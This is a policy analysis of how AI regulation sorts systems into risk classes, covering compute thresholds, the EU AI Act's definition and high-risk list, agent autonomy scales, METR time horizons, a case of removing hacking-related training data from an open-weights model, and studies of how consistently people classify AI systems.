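*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) argues that risk often depends less on a model's properties than on how people use it. In its example, experienced drivers take large Ford pickup trucks down a city street at 10 miles an hour, while inexperienced teenagers drive small Fiats at 90. The Fiats are more dangerous, despite having less power. Likewise, a small model that advises patients could do more harm than a huge one that never leaves a research laboratory. Bias, invented facts and disinformation can come from models far below the compute thresholds.

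This is convincing for everyday harms, but traffic law covers the vehicle as well as the driving. Drivers of heavy lorries usually need a special licence, however carefully they drive. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is similar, because its developer can't foresee every context in which people will use it, and a single bad one might be enough to cause great harm.

Frazier and Reddie's own proposal also relies on a property of the model. They want developers to disclose a model's training data so that experts can rate which uses it suits. For example, a model trained mostly on English-language records from North American hospitals may be unreliable in a rural clinic in sub-Saharan Africa, and fine-tuning may not fully correct this. Their scheme thus combines a production criterion with a use criterion. It should work well for specialised tools like the hospital model,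 but it would be less informative about a model trained on a large share of the public internet and sold for almost any purpose. They would keep compute thresholds as one possible trigger for closer scrutiny of data and intended uses.

Ratings of this kind, like the AI Act's high-risk list, depend on a system's intended use. People may use the system differently, as when a recruiter pastes résumés into a general chatbot, and a regulator can learn about that only after release.

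### Counting users and incidents

An effect criterion might count a system's users, the important decisions it influences or the incidents it causes. The number of users is the simplest measure, at least when the developer runs the system on its own computers. But a threshold based only on that number would include a recipe app with 50 million users and leave out a hiring tool used by 200 employers. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want regulators to also consider the type of use, especially in areas that shape people's lives, such as employment, housing, health and criminal justice.

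Incidents are a more direct measure of harm, but ranking models by total incidents can give the opposite order from ranking them by incidents per user. Suppose one chatbot has 50 million users and causes 1,000 reported injuries, while another has 10,000 users and causes 100. The first has injured ten times as many people, but a user of the second is 500 times as likely to be injured. A regulator deciding where to send investigators might start with the first, whereas someone choosing a chatbot should worry more about the second.

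Bommasani and colleagues recommend a reporting system like those for aircraft accidents and vaccine side effects. Developers would have to report incidents, and users could choose to. The list of reportable harms would be short at first, so that serious cases don't get lost among trivial ones, and regulators would extend it as they learned more. The main advantage over testing is that reports can reveal harms nobody predicted.

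An incident-reporting system needs staff to investigate the reports. Handling mandatory reports of cyberattacks in the United States is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years, although Bommasani and colleagues expect the benefits to be far larger. Many incidents will also go unreported. Some evidence suggests that compliance has been low even when reporting adverse reactions to vaccines is mandatory. If AI regulators put systems with more reported incidents in a stricter class, a company that looked hard for problems and reported them all could end up there while a careless competitor did not. Confidential reporting, which NASA runs for American aviation, gives people less reason to stay silent. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses a machine-learning model to find incidents in news reports. It therefore doesn't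 depend on companies to report them, but it will tend to miss incidents that journalists never hear about.

An effect criterion also applies only after someone has been affected. A regulator might accept that delay for a scheduling tool that sometimes books the wrong interview time. But the first catastrophe of the kind California's law describes could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

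## Can training method or autonomy do the sorting?

A developer knows its training method, like its training compute, before there is a model to test. It also decides how much autonomy to give a product before anyone uses it, so a rule based on either could apply early. The EU's lawmakers started with training method. The AI Act's final definition of AI seems to have dropped it, but training method still has a large effect on what the law covers.

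### From a list of techniques to inference

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, defined an AI system as software that produces content, predictions, recommendations or decisions and that its developer built with a technique on an annexed list:

- machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have supplied;
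- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The last entry could have covered a spreadsheet that fits a line to last year's sales. Lists of techniques also go out of date. The draft let the Commission add new techniques, but the law would not have covered them until the Commission did so.

Article 3(1) of the final Act has no list. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the new definition into seven elements. Under it, an AI system runs on machines, has some autonomy, pursues explicit or implicit objectives, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. It may keep learning after release but doesn't have to. According to the Act's preamble, the definition should be flexible enough for a fast-changing technology and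 should leave out simpler software that only carries out rules people have written.

The autonomy element excludes very little. A system has enough autonomy if it can produce an output that nobody specified exactly, even if someone types in every input. Only software that people control entirely by hand fails that test. The definition therefore has to rely mainly on inference to exclude software, and the preamble explains inference by the techniques that make it possible. These are machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which were the first two entries in the 2021 annex. The guidelines then count search and optimisation, from the third entry, as logic- and knowledge-based approaches, so much of the old list survives in the explanatory text.

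### What the Commission leaves out

The European Commission approved a draft of the guidelines on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition took effect, and adopted the final version in July. It excludes four kinds of software:

- programs that speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation, such as one that predicts network traffic to allocate a satellite's bandwidth;
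- basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database or charting sales;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks several moves ahead and scores positions by a fixed formula;
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

Technique alone can't explain these exclusions. The satellite program may use machine learning, and the chess program works by searching, which the same guidelines list as an AI technique. The Commission excludes simple predictors because of their performance, which is closer to a capability criterion. It also treats many years of established use as a sign that a program does only basic data processing.

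The guidelines' general reason is that some systems can infer, but have only a "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, point out that "limited capacity" is not defined. The guidelines give no test or threshold for it. The mention of adjusting output is also confusing, because elsewhere the guidelines allow a system to count as AI even if it doesn't learn after release. Before the guidelines were published, Schnitzer and colleagues watched 11 employees of a large company classify their own systems. The employees often struggled to tell whether a system met the definition.

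The definition matters a great deal for the hiring tool, since the high-risk list covers only AI systems. Consider three versions that each give a recruiter the same five names:

- One adds two points for each required qualification, using a formula the employer's staff wrote. It only follows human rules, so it is probably not AI under the Act.
- One uses logistic regression, a statistical method more than half a century old, to learn from past hires which applicants to favour. It learns from labelled data, as the guidelines say AI does, but they also mention logistic regression among the established methods in their optimisation exclusion. Its status is unclear.
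- One uses a large language model and is clearly AI.

If the employer's past hiring was biased, the version with logistic regression could repeat the bias as closely as any language model. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply to all three versions, but the high-risk duties might apply only to the last. The Act's use criterion therefore applies only to systems that first meet a production criterion.

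The guidelines warn against applying the definition mechanically, and only the EU's highest court can settle what it means. The European Commission has said it will update the guidelines as practical experience accumulates.

### Predictive and generative AI

Training method can also be used to separate predictive AI from generative AI. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue that most of the tools regulators built over the past decade assume predictive AI. A predictive model does one job, and its developer trains it on examples with known answers, such as old loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted". Wang and Barocas define a generative model as one trained by self-supervision, with no particular job beyond that training exercise. In self-supervision, the answers come from the data itself. For example, the developer hides words in a text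 and the model learns to fill them in.

They identify four differences that matter for policy.

Predictive systems mostly support decisions about people, so tools for hiring, lending and tenant screening raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation. A single generative model, by contrast, might write children's stories, legal documents and computer code. Those uses share only technical features, such as model size and compute, and rules based on these features end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

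The developer of a predictive model can test it on examples held back from training. A generative model is harder to test because it has no single task, and a new prompt or fine-tuning can change how it behaves.

Generative models raise legal questions about defamation, help with weapons and copyright in their output, each of which has its own body of law and experts.

A company that builds a predictive model usually knows what its customer wants it for. The developer of a general model may not foresee most of its uses, and once another company has adapted the model, it is hard to tell how much each is responsible for any harm.

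Wang and Barocas draw the line by method, but they note that other people draw it by output, with content on one side and predictions on the other. The two lines give different answers for some systems:

| | Produces new content | Produces a score, label or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-supervised, no specific task** | A chatbot that writes rejection letters | A language model that scores applicants |
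| **Trained with known answers for one task** | A translation program trained on paired sentences | A credit-scoring model trained on past loans |

The systems in the top right and bottom left are generative by one definition and not by the other. Wang and Barocas still classify a generative model as generative after someone has fine-tuned it to make predictions. They admit that BERT, an early language model from Google, is awkward for their definition, because its developers used self-supervision but it doesn't write fluent text. Even the contrast between content and prediction is blurred, since a chatbot writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires that the model can competently perform many different tasks, and mentions self-supervision only as an example.

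The four differences also don't all depend on the same thing. Responsibility is hard to divide when a general model is reused, so that difference depends on method. Copyright in the output depends on what the system produces. The difficulty of testing depends on whether the system has a fixed task. A language model that only scores applicants has one, which is why Gao and colleagues could test fourteen such models on thousands of matched pairs. Prompts still affect the results, but the tester knows what to look for. A lawmaker who classed that tool as "generative" and gave up on testing it for bias would be mistaken.

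Wang and Barocas want regulators to target applications and consequences in general, and they don't recommend using their distinction as a legal trigger. They would base rules on technical properties only under three conditions: rules that ignore the technology are impractical for the risk in question; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms. One candidate is a requirement that image generators include filters against sexual images of real people, because the harm is immediate, easy to cause and hard to undo. Their distinction is therefore more useful for choosing a regulatory method than for deciding which systems are dangerous.

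### Levels of automation in cars and agents

The car industry has a well-known scale of autonomy from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which divides driving automation into six levels. At level 0 the driver does everything, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. At level 4 no one needs to take over in those conditions, and at level 5 the car can drive anywhere a person could.

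The largest change in responsibility comes between levels 2 and 3, where the car takes over watching the road from the driver. The manufacturer assigns the level according to how it designed the feature, so a level 2 car is still level 2 even if its driver falls asleep and relies on automation the car doesn't have.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the car levels as evidence that such a scale can support regulation, and it calls for stricter controls on agents with more autonomy. But people have to agree on what the levels measure. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find scales based on the tasks an agent performs, on the agent's role and on the user's role. One they describe, by the researchers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, adapts the car levels to agents. At its lowest level, an agent handles a single task by itself. At the middle level,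 it handles most tasks but depends on a person for critical decisions, and at the highest, it does everything without oversight. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) has a similar scale from 0 to 5, in which an agent at level 3 can decide when to hand control back to a person.

The scale by Feng and colleagues rates agents only by the user's role. Their paper gives the example of an agent that can only do calculations but runs all day without supervision, so it has few powers and a lot of autonomy. It would probably be near the bottom of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because it performs one task, but could be at the top of Feng's. A rule for agents at "level 4 and above" would cover different agents depending on which scale the lawmaker meant.

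### One model at five levels

To show that autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues imagine an agent and vary only its autonomy. The agent always has the same model, the same tools (a web browser, a document editor and the ability to run code) and the same request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
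|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plans and runs the whole project |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work | Edit the plan and take over any task |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Comment, pause it and request changes |
| 4. Approver | Makes most decisions and asks for passwords or final approval | Approve or reject |
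| 5. Observer | Produces the finished report alone | Read the activity log or switch it off |

Sorting systems by how the model was made would put all five levels in the same class. Yet a mistake at level 1 affects one suggestion that the user can ignore, while one at level 5 could affect every later step.

Permissions are only part of the difference, because approval works only if the approver pays attention. Feng and colleagues worry that people at level 4 will approve whatever the agent proposes. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, experienced users let the agent act without step-by-step approval about twice as often as new users, which suggests that supervision loosens with familiarity. Those users may have learned when to trust the agent, so this isn't necessarily careless. Either way, a level assigned at launch may not describe the product a year later.

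The levels can also exaggerate differences in risk. Suppose a regulator worries about agents that can earn money on their own. One does so unaided, while another gets stuck until its user clicks "approve". The second would pass as safe in a test that allowed no help, even though it is about as dangerous as the first when its user is willing to click.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each setting the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the tools or the environment. To find the level, an evaluator would first run the agent without help, then gradually increase a user's involvement until the agent succeeded often enough. The level would depend on how much help the agent needed.

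This procedure still partly measures capability. An agent that never asks permission and often fails would need a lot of help to reach the pass mark, so it could get a low autonomy level even though nobody is in a position to stop it. A regulator would need to record separately how much help an agent needs and how much it can do without permission.

### METR's time horizons

METR, the organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a related ability in hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR has skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, if a task takes people t hours and the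 model's horizon is h hours:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(h / t)))

The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability is 50%. With a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6, a model would complete about 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour ones. It would reach 80% only on tasks that take people about 48 minutes or less, so the horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it.

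A time horizon measures what a model can do when testers leave it to work on a task alone, whereas the 45-minute stretches that Anthropic recorded for Claude Code measure what users allowed the agent to do. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that users let the model work alone. It also doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, since it might finish in ten minutes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results, from November 2026. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour on METR's earlier tasks. At the current rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so if the trend continued, a legal threshold set at today's best result would be about a tenth of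 the best result by late 2027.

In the same update, METR warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. In January METR (2026) doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but these still made up only 31 of 228. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had to estimate the human time for many of the longest tasks instead of measuring it. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A regulator with a 24-hour threshold could not have told whether the model was above or below it. The choice of statistical model also affects the estimates more when AI models complete nearly every task. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed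 less.

The November update added longer tasks, which should help with that problem, but another limitation is that the tasks have checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent with a 27-hour horizon on programming could therefore be a poor choice for a much shorter task that depends on judgement, like deciding whether an unusual career makes someone a good candidate.

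Equal ratios between time horizons don't always mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

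The overall trend is more robust than the individual scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the differences between people, could make each model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. This makes the scores harder to use in regulation, because a law has to classify individual models. The trend is better suited to deciding how often to revise a threshold.

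*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which used models' scores on a general capability index. But a gap in this direction is plausible, because real work involves unclear instructions and goals that change halfway through. A regulator who used the test figure to forecast unsupervised office work would probably expect too much of these models.

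### Production or behaviour?

One way to sort these criteria is to ask whether a system could change class while its model stayed the same. It couldn't under a rule about machine learning or self-supervision, so those are production criteria. The type of output concerns what the system does, because the same language model can write a letter and then score applicants. A time horizon is a capability criterion. It can also change without retraining if someone gives the model better tools, though METR would have to rerun the tests to measure the change.

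An autonomy level can describe either how a system was made or what it does. A level that the developer assigns describes how the system was made, but not how the model was trained. A level that an evaluator infers from records of use is closer to a criterion based on the system's effects.

The employer may control the hiring tool's most important setting, which is whether a person reviews its suggestions. The Commission's guidelines treat the suggestion of a candidate as a recommendation while a person reviews it, and as a decision once the software applies it automatically. An employer could make that change in a settings menu without telling the provider. A rule based on autonomy would therefore have to bind employers as well as the companies that sell them the tool.

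## Are the systems in one class alike?

Two copies of the same hiring tool can behave differently if employers choose different settings. The AI Act puts systems with far less in common into the same class. Its class of models with systemic risk covers several generations of technology, and its high-risk class can include both a system that controls a lift's doors and a program that ranks job applicants. Critics of the NOVA food classification similarly object that it puts cola and bran cereal in the same class.

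### Old and new models above 10^25 FLOP

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU threshold, so the AI Act makes the same presumption about GPT-4 as about a much stronger model from late 2026. METR put GPT-4's time horizon at about five minutes, compared with up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, though the later models were tested on harder tasks. Metabrain, from the oil company Aramco, is also above the threshold, at roughly 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. The class has no upper limit, so it would also include a model trained with a hundred times as much compute as Metabrain.

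OpenAI could contest the presumption for GPT-4 now that newer models have overtaken it. But the presumption doesn't expire by itself, so someone has to contest it for each ageing model.

Even models of the same age trained with equal compute can differ in ability. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, says the design of one of its models gives 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute. If that is right, training a model of the new design with 10^25 FLOP would produce about the same ability as training one of the old design with 2.5 × 10^25.

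The models above the threshold are alike in one way, since nearly all of them are language models. Image and scientific models usually take much less compute. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, reported using about 150,000 hours of chip time, on chips that perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. Even at full speed, those chips would have performed about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, about a sixtieth of the EU threshold. ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP.

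A compute figure therefore means different things in different fields. A language model trained with as little compute as Stable Diffusion would be weak by today's standards, but an image generator trained with that much can produce the intimate images that the AI Act's newest ban covers. President Biden's executive order accounted for this by setting a much lower threshold for biological models. Lowering the EU threshold for all models to cover image and protein models would also cover many ordinary chatbots.

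### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two models from the same developer, trained with about the same compute, can differ in how dangerous they are. In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model it made by further training its July model, Kimi K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this further training grew. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Because it planned to publish the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify it, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

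Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, a model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

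| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro with the security material left in | 90.5% |
| V4.1-Flash, from the rival company DeepSeek | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Removing that training material raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. A compute figure would not reflect this change, because it is a count of operations and does not depend on what the training material was about. The two versions presumably took similar amounts of compute, so no compute threshold could sensibly separate them.

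The removal still made a much smaller difference than the move from K3 to the released model, which scored almost 48 points higher. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the new model's overall gains to "substantially larger post-training compute", so a full count of training operations would show a difference between the two models, but it might not put them in different classes. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, so by the usual formula it would reach 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion training tokens. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 15.5 trillion tokens for a smaller predecessor, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If Moonshot trained K3 on slightly more text than that, K3 was already above the threshold and is in the same class as K3.1 Pro, although it solved a third of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved four-fifths. Epoch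 AI would count the two as one model, because its list groups releases built on the same base.

This problem applies to compute, but not to all production criteria. A law could instead sort models by their training data, as Biden's order partly did. But a rule that cleared any model trained without security material would have cleared K3.1 Pro, which had no such training and still solves 81% of the tasks. Much of its hacking skill apparently comes from learning to program.

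Government tests show that leading AI models can differ widely in cyber capabilities. In July, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government bodies that test AI models, examined Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran an attacker's code, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the strongest American models completed 28.5. Yet The Decoder notes that K3 scored close to those American models on popular general benchmarks.

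The government results are also a reason to be cautious about Moonshot's percentages. Moonshot's tasks also required running an attacker's code, but K3 solved a third of them, so they were probably easier than the government's. The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is more informative than either score alone.

### Lift doors and job applicants

The high-risk class contains systems that do unrelated jobs. For the product route, the European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of AI that counts as a safety component. These include a camera system that stops a factory robot when a person comes near, and systems that shut down equipment when gas builds up, time the closing of a lift's doors, or choose where to spray chemicals on a field. Such components can share the high-risk class with tools that rank applicants. In appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe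 Bets?*, a study of German start-ups, the high-risk companies are concentrated in health and social work, transport, human resources and operations.

The Act can also put nearly identical software in different classes. The Commission treats monitoring for wear as a safety function if a missed repair could harm people or property. A program that detects worn bearings by sound might therefore be low-risk on a factory's packing line, where a missed fault only delays some orders. It might be high-risk on a wind turbine that meets the Act's other conditions, because a missed fault there could bring down a blade. A classification by production method would put both programs in the same class despite this difference in risk.

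The provider's stated purpose doesn't determine whether software belongs to the class. Software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently isn't meant as a safety feature, but under the draft it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only learns a family's preferred heating times is outside the class, since the worst result of a malfunction is a cold house or a high bill.

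High-risk systems aren't all subject to the same requirements, either. Like the AI in an industrial press, lane assistance in a car can be high-risk even if most of the Act's requirements don't apply to it directly.

### Alike in what?

One defence of mixed classes of AI is that their members need to be alike only in what their duties address. Fire rules for buildings follow the same reasoning. Hotels, hospitals and nightclubs have little in common, but people may need to leave any of them quickly in a fire. One rule about the number of exits therefore suits all three, while a rule about moving patients who can't walk suits only the hospital.

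Developers have a duty to protect models with systemic risk against theft, but this is not equally worthwhile for every model in the class. It is worthwhile if a thief would gain something dangerous that isn't already available. An unreleased model at the frontier meets that condition however its developer trained it. GPT-4 barely does, because anyone can download a better model. K3.1 Pro met it until early November, when Moonshot published the weights.

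The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models puts conditions on its security commitment. The commitment ends once a model's weights are public, and it exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download. The code is voluntary, but it shows how lawmakers could keep a broad class without requiring pointless work for some of the models in it. The duty to test models needs fewer conditions, because testing suits any model whose abilities are still uncertain. Moonshot, for example, learned through testing that removing the security material had left most of the hacking skill in place.

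The duty to manage risk requires providers of high-risk systems to look for ways their systems could cause harm and to reduce those risks. It suits both the lift doors and the hiring tool because it leaves the details to the provider. The lift company can check whether the doors could trap someone's hand, and the software company can check whether equally qualified applicants get different scores. The Act also lets makers of regulated products add the AI risks to the safety procedures they already have.

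However, that flexibility weakens the defence. A duty to look for risks and reduce them would suit almost any product, even a toaster, so the fact that it suits every high-risk system is no evidence that lawmakers chose well which systems to put in the class.

More specific duties fit some systems in the class better than others. Checking whether training data represents the people affected makes sense for a hiring tool, and also for the lift, since a door sensor trained mostly on adults might miss a small child. The provider of a gas detector would instead have to check that the data covers the right gases and conditions. Poorly fitting duties can be expensive. The appliedAI Institute for Europe cites a 2021 estimate that complying with the Act would cost a company with 50 employees between €216,000 and €319,000 for one product in the first year.

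### Would finer classes help?

Dividing a class helps only if it separates systems that differ in a way that matters. If the EU added a higher tier at 10^26 FLOP, GPT-4 would be separated from the largest recent models, but most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train and would stay in the lower tier with GPT-4. Both versions of K3.1 Pro would probably also be in the same tier as each other.

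Dividing by type of danger looks more promising. OpenAI's framework rates biological and cyber capabilities separately, so a model can need strong safeguards against one kind of misuse and not the other. That would suit a model like K3, which was close to the leading models overall but well behind them at hacking. But this approach requires a good test for each danger, and subgroups can be unreliable when there is little evidence, as with savoury snacks in the nutrition studies.

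More classes also mean more borders, and so more systems whose class is in doubt. Suppose testers score systems from 0 to 100, the scores are evenly spread, and any score could be wrong by up to two points. With a single border at 50, about 4% of systems are close enough to be put in the wrong class. With four borders, at 20, 40, 60 and 80, about 16% are. If the full set of duties costs €200,000 and the cost rises in equal steps, a mistake costs €200,000 at the single border and €50,000 at any of the four. The total amount of money in doubt is the same, but there are four times as many systems to argue about, and each argument takes up the time of lawyers and officials however little money depends on it. The benefit of having more classes is that the duties fit better for systems that aren't near a border.

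EU product law also handles variety by varying the inspection. It has eight main procedures, labelled A to H. Under procedure A, the manufacturer of a simple, low-risk product checks it without outside help. The others generally involve an outside body in checking the design, the production or both, and lawmakers are supposed to match the procedure to the product's risk and complexity. Under the European Commission's draft, a manufacturer's choice of procedure doesn't change the AI Act classification, so an AI safety component in a toy is still high-risk even if the manufacturer may skip the toy's usual outside check by following official standards.

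## Do different people put a system in the same class?

Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool classifies it first, and a national authority may check the decision later. If the two read the rules differently, the provider might skip duties it has or spend a large sum on duties it doesn't have. The most direct way to measure that risk is to have many people classify the same systems and compare their answers, as Braesco and colleagues did with foods. No published study seems to have done this on a similar scale for the Act now in force. The closest is a test with sixteen people and eight systems, which used a 2021 draft of the law. The largest recent study covers hundreds of companies, but it published only one final answer for each.

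### How many start-ups are high-risk?

The appliedAI Institute for Europe did that larger study in 2026, classifying 628 German AI start-ups. A search program collected descriptions of 2,451 applications from the start-ups' websites and product pages. Five language models from different companies then classified each application, and the institute used the most common answer. Two human reviewers checked every result, and the institute gave each start-up the class of its riskiest application.

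The reviewers could not settle on a class for 69 start-ups. Of the other 559, they put 142 (25.4%) in the high-risk class, 147 (26.3%) in the class with only transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) in the low-risk class. They found no prohibited systems. The table compares the models' vote with these final classes.

| Final class | Models voted high-risk | Models voted transparency duties | Models voted low-risk |
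|---|---|---|---|
| **High-risk** | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| **Transparency duties** | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| **Low-risk** | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The models' vote matched the final class for 501 start-ups, or 89.6%, which gives a kappa of about 0.84. The reviewers saw the models' answer before they gave their own, so the 89.6% shows how often they let that answer stand. The kappa for packaged foods was far lower, at 0.32, but it measures something different because the French food specialists sorted the products separately.

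When the reviewers corrected the models, they moved 57 start-ups to a lighter class and only one to a stricter class. Perhaps the models were so cautious that they missed almost nothing, or perhaps reviewers who saw "low-risk" on the screen rarely looked for reasons to disagree. The study would have been a better check if it had hidden the models' answers and reported how often the two reviewers agreed with each other. But its stated aim was exploratory mapping, and it deliberately used a lighter method than a regulator would need.

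Without the corrections, the models' vote would have put 197 start-ups, or 35%, in the high-risk class. Counting all 628 start-ups, the high-risk share could be anywhere from 23%, if none of the 69 unresolved cases belongs in that class, to 34%, if all of them do.

Some of those 69 were unclear because the public descriptions left out a deciding fact. One company sold software that analyses batteries, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether it performed a safety function. Another sold software that tracked people's movements in video and might or might not have been able to identify them. The companies would know the answers, so the share of unclear cases should be smaller when providers classify the systems. Other cases depend on details that a provider could easily overlook. Software that plans staff shifts might be low-risk if it uses only the expected number of customers, but high-risk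 if it also uses the employees' personal characteristics.

The reviewers also ignored the exemption in Article 6(3), because the European Commission had not yet published guidance on it. This probably inflates the high-risk share. It also leaves out a step on which people could easily disagree. As *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes, lawmakers assessed risk in the abstract when they drew up the classes, but a provider that wants the exemption has to assess the risk of one particular system.

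### Start-ups and applications are different units

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that this estimate does not apply to German start-ups, but its own figure counts companies rather than applications. The average start-up in its study had about four applications, and a start-up was classed as high-risk if even one of its applications was.

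Suppose that 7% of all applications are high-risk and that each start-up has a random mix of four. The share of start-ups with at least one high-risk application would be:

1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.25

So a 25% share of start-ups is compatible with a share of applications near the bottom of the Commission's range. A company that makes one high-risk medical product probably makes others, so the share of applications is likely above 7%. Counting applications directly would show the actual share.

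Earlier studies used drafts of the Act and reached different totals. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) sorted German AI systems under the 2021 draft and found that the law would regulate about 30% of them. appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) examined 106 systems used in companies. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anything from 18% to 58%. Most of the unclear cases were in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

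The share of unclear cases fell from 40% in that sample to 11% in the 2026 study. The final law may well be clearer than the drafts, but the samples and methods also changed. When the 2026 reviewers disagreed about a label, they discussed it and chose the "most reasonable" class, so some doubtful cases would have been counted as clear.

### Sixteen people and eight systems

The test most like the food survey comes from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. For *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) recruited 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background. The participants sorted eight systems into the draft Act's four risk classes: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Four of the systems were obvious cases from the draft, such as a spam filter. The other four came from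 published work that described them as difficult.

Each person classified four systems using only the relevant parts of the draft, then the other four using a decision tree, a chart of up to twelve questions that leads to a class. Eight people classified each system in each way. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but works with many raters and missing answers. By the usual convention, a value below 0.67 is too low for even tentative conclusions.

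| | Draft text only | With the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| **Obvious systems, everyone** | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| **Obvious systems, legal background** | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| **Obvious systems, no legal background** | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| **Difficult systems, everyone** | 0.23 | 0.09 |

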